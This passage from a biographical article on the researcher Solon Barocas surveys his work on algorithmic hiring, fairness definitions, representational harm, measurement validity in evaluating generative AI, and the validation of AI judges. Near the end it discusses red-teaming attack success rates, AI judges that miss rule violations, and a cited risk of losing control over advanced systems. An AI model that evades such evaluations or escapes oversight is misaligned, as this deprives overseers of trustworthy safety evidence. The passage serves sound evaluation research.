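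Barocas joined Cornell's information science faculty in July 2017, after a postdoctoral post at Microsoft Research, according to his Federalist Society biography. His colleagues at Cornell included Levy and Jon Kleinberg, a computer scientist known for his work on networks and algorithms.

That year the MacArthur Foundation gave the department $900,000 for an initiative on "AI in the Social Interest". This appears to have become Artificial Intelligence, Policy, and Practice (AIPP), which Barocas co-leads. AIPP received a further $750,000 in 2020 and again in 2023, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Cornell University Information Science Department*. It brings together researchers from several disciplines, trains younger ones and tries to inform policy. Barocas and Levy jointly advised the doctoral student Briana Vecchione, who works on ways to find and reduce algorithmic bias. She was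 a fellow of Facebook's research programme in 2020, so companies were funding the field's students as well as its conference.

One study from this group followed up on the argument about hiring that Barocas had made with Selbst. By 2019 many companies were selling algorithms to screen job applicants, often promising less bias, but outsiders knew little about how the algorithms worked. Manish Raghavan, then Kleinberg's doctoral student, led the research with Barocas, Kleinberg and Levy. They presented it at the 2020 conference as *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*.

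They identified 18 vendors of such software and read what each had made public. For each, they recorded what applicants had to do, where the training data came from, what the model predicted, and what the company disclosed about checking it for accuracy and bias. Some vendors asked applicants questions or had them play games, and others analysed recorded video interviews. Some trained a new model for each client on data about its existing employees, which carried the risk of inherited bias that Barocas and Selbst had described.

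Most of the vendors mentioned bias, but few explained what they did about it. Those that did mostly cited the federal four-fifths guideline on selection rates. HireVue, which analysed video interviews, described testing a model for unequal selection rates, removing the features that contributed to them, and retraining it. The developer needs data on race or sex to do this, but the finished model uses neither when it scores an applicant. Raghavan and his co-authors thought this easier to defend under discrimination law than many methods from the research literature, which treat applicants from different groups differently when deciding.

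They were less satisfied with the guideline as a measure of fairness. It compares the rates at which a test selects people from each group, but not whether the test selects the right people. A video system that reads some people's faces poorly could select from every group at the same rate, even if its choices within one group were close to random.

The study could report only what vendors chose to publish and could not check whether it was true. Pymetrics was one of the 18 vendors. The later audit that Young and colleagues criticised had the access this study lacked, but in exchange the company paid for and defined the work.

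### The limits of fairness tests

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan posted chapters of their textbook, *Fairness and Machine Learning* (2022), online for several years while writing it, and teachers used them in courses before it was finished. The book reduces the many statistical definitions of fairness to essentially three. Independence requires a model to select people from each group at the same rate. Separation requires the same error rates across groups. In hiring, people who would do the job well must have the same chance of selection whatever their group, and the same must hold among people who would not. Sufficiency requires a decision to mean the same thing whatever a person's group. If 80 percent of the people selected from one group do the job well, 80 percent of those selected from another should too, and the share of rejected people who would have done well should also be the same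 across groups.

Suppose two groups have 100 applicants each, and 50 people in the first group and 30 in the second would do the job well. A test selects 80 percent of the good applicants in each group and 20 percent of the rest, so it satisfies separation. From the first group it selects 40 good applicants and 10 others. From the second it selects 24 good applicants and 14 others. The selection rates are 50 and 38 percent, which violates independence. The share of selected people who would do well is 80 percent in the first group and 63 percent in the second, which violates sufficiency.

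Better programming cannot remove the conflict between separation and sufficiency. If p is the share of good applicants in a group, t the share of them whom the test selects, and f the share of the others whom it selects, then the ratio of good to bad among those selected is

p/(1 − p) × t/f.

Separation makes t and f the same in both groups. If p differs, the ratio must differ too, unless the test never selects a bad applicant. Kleinberg, Raghavan and the economist Sendhil Mullainathan had proved a related result for risk scores in 2016. An employer therefore has to choose which kind of equality matters for the decision at hand.

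Barocas and his co-authors also argue that a model can meet one of the definitions and still be blatantly unfair. In the same example, an employer could interview the first group carefully and select 40 good applicants, then pick 40 people from the second group at random. The selection rates would be equal, but only about 12 of the 40 chosen at random would do the job well. The employer might later cite their poor results as a reason to hire fewer people from that group. The textbook therefore advises against treating any of the definitions as a target for a model to optimise.

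The definitions also don't account for why a gap exists. One employer may select fewer women because it marks down their applications, and another because most women applied for its most competitive posts. Both could report the same selection rates, though only the first has treated women worse because they are women. The textbook uses causal models for such cases, which require assumptions about how the world works that cannot be derived from the figures alone.

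A broader objection is that studying single decisions diverts attention from laws, schools and other institutions that disadvantage people long before they apply for anything. The textbook accepts much of this. For example, it suggests that courts, which use predictions of who will miss a hearing to decide whom to detain, might do better to offer transport and child care. But it defends the study of discrimination on practical grounds, because people can make a claim against a particular employer or agency and demand changes that it has the power to make.

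Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan acknowledge that their book relies on American law and Western moral philosophy, and that they have no first-hand experience of the oppression that algorithms contribute to. They also expected some readers to see their attempt at balance as "a sort of bothsideism". The book may also frustrate someone who has to choose a fairness test for a particular model, because it explains what is wrong with each test but offers no direct guide to making fair decisions.

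## Microsoft Research and the measurement of harms from AI

Barocas has worked at Microsoft Research twice. He was first a postdoctoral researcher there, after Princeton and before Cornell, some time between July 2015 and July 2017. His Federalist Society biography lists his group as Society, Ethics, and AI, while the World Science Festival lists it as Fairness, Accountability, Transparency, and Ethics in AI (FATE). He had returned by May 2020, when a paper listed him at both Microsoft Research and Cornell. An undated biography from CFA Society New York lists him as a researcher at Microsoft and an assistant professor at Cornell. Later profiles list him as an adjunct at Cornell, a title universities usually give to people whose main job is elsewhere.

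Official pages give different current titles for Barocas. In September 2026 Microsoft's staff page listed him as a Senior Principal Researcher and an adjunct assistant professor at Cornell. In May 2026 the Berkman Klein Center listed him as a Principal Researcher and an adjunct associate professor. The Microsoft titles probably differ because of timing, since Microsoft Research still used the lower one in November 2025. The Cornell title is harder to settle, because his IAPP profile also gives "associate" and Data & Society's page also gives "assistant".

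Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, lists Barocas as a faculty associate. The title is open to people who work elsewhere, and Selbst, who teaches law at the University of California, Los Angeles, also holds it. Barocas is also an affiliated fellow of Yale Law School's Information Society Project and a non-resident fellow of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group.

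A WORK180 job advertisement for a post starting in July 2022 named seven members of the FATE group in New York, including Barocas, Hanna Wallach, Alexandra Chouldechova and Kate Crawford. Barocas and Wallach have published together since 2017, often on how a system can harm people without making any decision about them, a question his work with Selbst had left aside.

### Allocative and representational harm

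In 2017 Barocas, Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Wallach presented a paper that separated two kinds of harm. An allocative harm occurs when a system unfairly denies members of a group a resource or an opportunity, such as a loan or a job. A representational harm occurs when a system demeans a group, stereotypes it or fails to recognise that it exists. For example, an image search for "doctor" that returns mostly men may lead people to think of medicine as men's work, even if the search itself doesn't deny anyone a job.

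Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues soon used the distinction to examine other research. *Language (Technology) is Power* (2020) surveyed 146 papers on "bias" in software that processes written language. Su Lin Blodgett, then at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, led the work. The team searched the field's main archive for the words "bias" and "fairness", followed citations to find papers the search had missed, and recorded each paper's stated reasons why bias mattered and what its method measured or was meant to fix.

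The papers' stated reasons for the research often didn't match their methods. Thirty papers gave allocative harm as a reason, but only four had a method for measuring or reducing it. Others measured stereotypes in software and suggested that these might later affect the screening of job applicants, without checking whether they did. Twenty-three papers gave a vague reason or none.

Papers also used the same term for different problems. Some found "racial bias" in programs that scored a sentence differently when it contained a name associated with Black Americans. Others found it in programs that rated tweets with features of African-American English as more offensive. The first problem concerns the people a text mentions, and the second concerns its writers. Blodgett and colleagues argued that beliefs about a way of speaking readily become beliefs about its speakers. They asked researchers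 to state which system behaviours harm whom and why, to work with the people affected, and to treat representational harm as serious even if it affects no one's employment.

In 2023, Jared Katzman and Angelina Wang led a similar study of software that tags photographs, *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, with Barocas, Blodgett and Wallach among their co-authors. The paper describes four representational harms: treating a social group as a fixed category that anyone can see, stereotyping the group, demeaning it and erasing it. Google Photos once demeaned Black people by tagging a picture of them "gorillas". A system that has tags for Christian objects but none for a menorah erases Judaism.

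They then sorted existing ways of measuring unfairness into five types and found that each could measure all four harms. To study stereotyping, for instance, a researcher could

- search for tags such as "girly";
- check whether men's pictures get more tags about professions and women's more about appearance;
- compare how accurately the system tags male and female doctors;
- submit similar portraits of male and female executives and see whether the tags change; or
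- inspect which part of a picture the system relied on when it mistook a woman for a man.

These can give different answers, and a number from any one of them doesn't reveal which harm the researcher was concerned about.

Reducing one harm can increase another. A company could remove all gender tags so that its software no longer guesses gender from appearance. But the software might then tag a photograph of marching suffragists with "people", "walking" and "street", and leave out why they were there. Katzman and colleagues thought the right choice depended on the use. A social media company might drop gender tags, while the developers of a tool that describes pictures to blind people might keep them.

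Generative AI has since made these problems harder to contain, partly because no one can inspect everything a chatbot might write. *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* (2026) points out that a credit model represents people only as more or less creditworthy, whereas a chatbot can describe any social group in almost any context and pose as a member of it.

### A framework from the social sciences

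In *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai et al., 2025), Barocas, Wallach and 18 co-authors proposed a general method for evaluating generative AI systems. They argued that concepts like stereotyping and reasoning, like democracy and ideology, have disputed meanings and can't be observed directly. Political scientists have measured such concepts for decades, so the team adapted a framework that two of them, Robert Adcock and David Collier, had published in 2001. A November 2024 version of the paper had already set out the adapted framework's four levels.

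Suppose a company wants to know how much its chatbot demeans people. It starts at the first level with a background concept, which covers everything people might mean by demeaning text. The company narrows this to a systematised concept, an explicit definition of what it will measure. It might choose three groups (women, people over 40 and people with disabilities) and three patterns drawn from research in linguistics and psychology (likening a group to animals, to objects or to a disease). It decides to count every occurrence and add up the counts.

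Once it has a definition, the company builds measurement instruments, the third level. It chooses people to read the chatbot's replies, writes guidelines with examples and counterexamples, trains the readers and sets up a procedure for adding up their counts. Finally, it applies these instruments to 1,000 replies picked at random from a month of ordinary use. The resulting counts, say 30 in total, are the measurements, the fourth level.

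Separating the levels mainly helps people see what they are disagreeing about. A disabled user might object that the list leaves out calling disabled people "inspirational". She is challenging the definition, and if the company accepts her point, the total might rise to 45. If the readers instead overlooked ten comparisons to animals, the definition can stay but the training needs to improve. She can join the argument about the definition without understanding the software. Barocas and Selbst had seen the same opportunity in an employer's choice of what counts as a good employee.

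Wallach and colleagues list seven checks on whether the total means what the company thinks it means.

- **Face validity** asks whether the definition and the instruments look reasonable. It is subjective, so it needs support from the other checks.
- **Content validity** asks whether the definition covers the important parts of the concept and nothing else, and whether the instruments match the definition. This includes the way they combine the counts. Simple addition treats three insults in one reply like one insult in each of three replies, and the company should have a reason for that.
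- **Convergent validity** asks whether another instrument that has already passed such checks gives similar results.
- **Discriminant validity** asks whether the results differ from measurements of something else. If the counts rise and fall exactly with general hostility, the readers may only be counting rudeness.
- **Hypothesis validity** asks whether the results confirm something already known, for example that demeaning replies are a common cause of complaints.
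- **Predictive validity** asks whether the results predict something related but separate, such as whether the user's message had mentioned one of the groups.
- **Consequential validity** asks what happens when people act on the results. A company that blocks every reply with a count above zero might also block a disabled user who wants help writing about insults she has received.

The total also depends on which replies the company sampled. Ordinary use says little about what the chatbot writes when someone deliberately provokes it.

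According to Wallach and colleagues, developers of AI tests often go straight from a broad concept to building a test. Two widely used tests of stereotyping, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, defined stereotypes only in general terms and left crowdworkers to decide whether a true generalisation about a group counts. Tests of mathematical reasoning have a related problem, as some scores rise with how often the numbers in a question appeared in the system's training data, which should have nothing to do with reasoning.

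In the paper, Wallach and colleagues answered objections they had heard in conversation. Some people said they already checked their instruments against labelled examples. Wallach and colleagues replied that this tests only one narrow kind of validity, and that the labels may come from a definition nobody examined. Others said they had no time to consult social scientists. Wallach and colleagues said the framework doesn't require it, though they recommended it when much depends on the result. They agreed that adopting the framework would take a lot of work, and added that any improvement would.

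That last answer leaves open how much effort the work takes. In *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (2026), researchers tried using AI to draft the definitions, but two experts still spent about 15 hours each assessing the drafts. Efforts to widen participation are also at an early stage. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) uses the framework but reports little earlier work on how to involve community members in writing definitions. Wallach and colleagues concede that nobody can say definitively how much validity is enough, or promise that better measurements will lead to better policy.

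Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026) argue in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* that evaluators should study how a person's abilities change over time and pay less attention to the system's output. A tutoring program, for instance, should leave students better at solving problems without it. They reviewed 28 cases in which AI systems did well on standard tests but disappointed in use, such as coding tools whose solutions had security flaws nearly 40 percent of the time. Their proposal is compatible with the framework, which also covers a system's effects on people, and an evaluator would still have to define "better at solving problems". But it suggests that a carefully validated count of demeaning replies could miss how those replies affect the people who read them.

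### AI judges and comparisons of safety

Few companies can pay people to read every reply an AI model gives, so many use another model to rate the replies. They usually test this judge by comparing its ratings with a single correct answer for each item, taken from several human raters. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) examined what happens when an item has more than one reasonable rating.

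Suppose ten people rate a comment as toxic or not. Four think only "toxic" is reasonable, two think only "not toxic" is, and four could accept either. If the instructions force a choice and those last four pick "not toxic", the official answer is "not toxic" by six votes to four, although eight of the ten thought "toxic" was reasonable. The vote would be the same if four people accepted only "toxic" and six accepted only "not toxic". Guerdan and colleagues proved that, in general, an evaluator cannot tell from forced choices which kind of group gave the ratings, even if the raters make no mistakes.

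The company may therefore choose the wrong judge. If it wants to filter anything that most people could reasonably call toxic, it needs a judge that flags this comment, but that judge would score lower on the usual test. In the version published at NeurIPS, which covered 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, judges picked the usual way performed up to 31 percent worse than those picked by letting raters select every reasonable answer. Adding a "maybe" option is a cheaper remedy. In the team's simulations, one rating per item with this option worked as well as three without it.

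A similar problem affects red teaming, in which testers try to make an AI system do something it should not. They often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that worked, and use it to claim that one system is safer than another. In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, including Barocas and Wallach, argued that these comparisons often do not support that claim.

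They compare the practice with a drug trial in which 65 percent of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40 percent on the old one. Those figures describe the patients in the trial. To conclude that the drug is better, doctors also need to know whether the result would hold for other patients and whether three-year survival is the right standard, given side effects and cost. If the researchers had followed the new-treatment group for only two years, the comparison would be invalid no matter how many patients they enrolled.

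Chouldechova and colleagues draw two conditions from this. The first, conceptual coherence, requires the two rates to estimate comparable things, which depends on the requests the testers tried, the conditions they worked under and what they counted as success. The second is measurement validity. Suppose two systems each break the rules in 20 of 100 attempts, but the AI judge misses half of the second system's violations because of how that system words its replies. The measured rates would be 20 and 10 percent, making the second system look twice as safe. A precise definition doesn't guarantee validity either. A tester could define failure as any reply containing the word "hibiscus" and count those replies perfectly without measuring whether the system breaks the rules.

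*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) objects that this diagnosis is only qualitative and does not specify how far the evidence falls short or when more testing would help. The objection matters most for rare failures. If a system fails once in 10,000 attempts, a test of 1,000 attempts has about a 90 percent chance of finding nothing. More attempts would eventually reveal such a failure, but they would not correct for a judge that misses half the violations.

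### Regulating general-purpose AI

Barocas and Selbst examined these difficulties in law with the student Jennifer Wang and the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst et al., 2025) argues that lawmakers designed most of their tools for predictive systems built for one task, and that some of those tools do not suit the general-purpose models behind chatbots.

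A company that builds a model to screen job applicants knows what the model is for and can test it on past cases with known outcomes. A general-purpose model might screen applicants, write children's stories or draft contracts, and these uses have few risks in common. Testing the model alone cannot show how it will behave in each use. Generative systems also raise questions about copyright, defamation and weapons that hiring software rarely did, and each has its own body of law and experts.

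Responsibility is also harder to assign, because one company may train the model, another adapt it and a third build it into a product. American law can often separate a faulty component from the product around it, but adapting a model changes the model itself, so a court would have to work out what each company caused.

Their first recommendation is to regulate the uses and effects of AI. A rule aimed at the model can refer to little except technical features, such as the computing power used in training, so it is "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". A threshold for computing power could miss a small program that spreads misinformation and catch a large climate model. Such rules also encourage evasion. When the European Union regulated crops altered by one genetic technique, seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which may be at least as risky.

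They would allow technical rules as a last resort, when rules about use are impractical, the benefits outweigh the costs, and the harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology. One possible rule would require image generators to block sexual images of real people made without their consent.

The paper also says that general-purpose AI presents a risk of catastrophe that task-specific AI does not, citing the misuse of AI to create biological weapons and the loss of control over advanced systems. It supports technical rules to prevent such harm because action after the event may come too late. It gives no probability of catastrophe and attributes the call for a pause in AI development to others. The paper is a joint statement by four authors, so it doesn't establish how likely Barocas himself thinks a catastrophe is.

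The argument is incomplete because the paper doesn't explain what evidence would satisfy its second condition. That condition requires harm to be plausible and supported by evidence, but according to the paper, catastrophic scenarios have little or no historical data behind them.

The third recommendation is to look at every step that leads to a harm, including those that don't involve AI. Someone making a biological weapon would need materials and a laboratory as well as knowledge, so controls on suppliers may keep working even if AI spreads the knowledge. But regulators should check whether AI also offers ways around those controls.

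### Working for a company that builds AI

Barocas and his colleagues study how to test and regulate the kinds of AI systems that Microsoft sells. The measurement paper has 20 authors, 17 of whom worked at Microsoft Research, and it acknowledges support from one of the company's fellowship programmes. The red-teaming paper's six authors all worked for Microsoft. Wallach and colleagues say that they drew on their experience of evaluating AI systems in industry, which outside researchers would find hard to get.

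In 2022, the FATE group advertised a postdoctoral post in which the researcher could pursue "their own research agenda". A recruitment advertisement for a junior post doesn't show how the company treats a senior researcher whose findings it dislikes. Barocas had acknowledged a conflict of interest when he reviewed FAccT's sponsorship.
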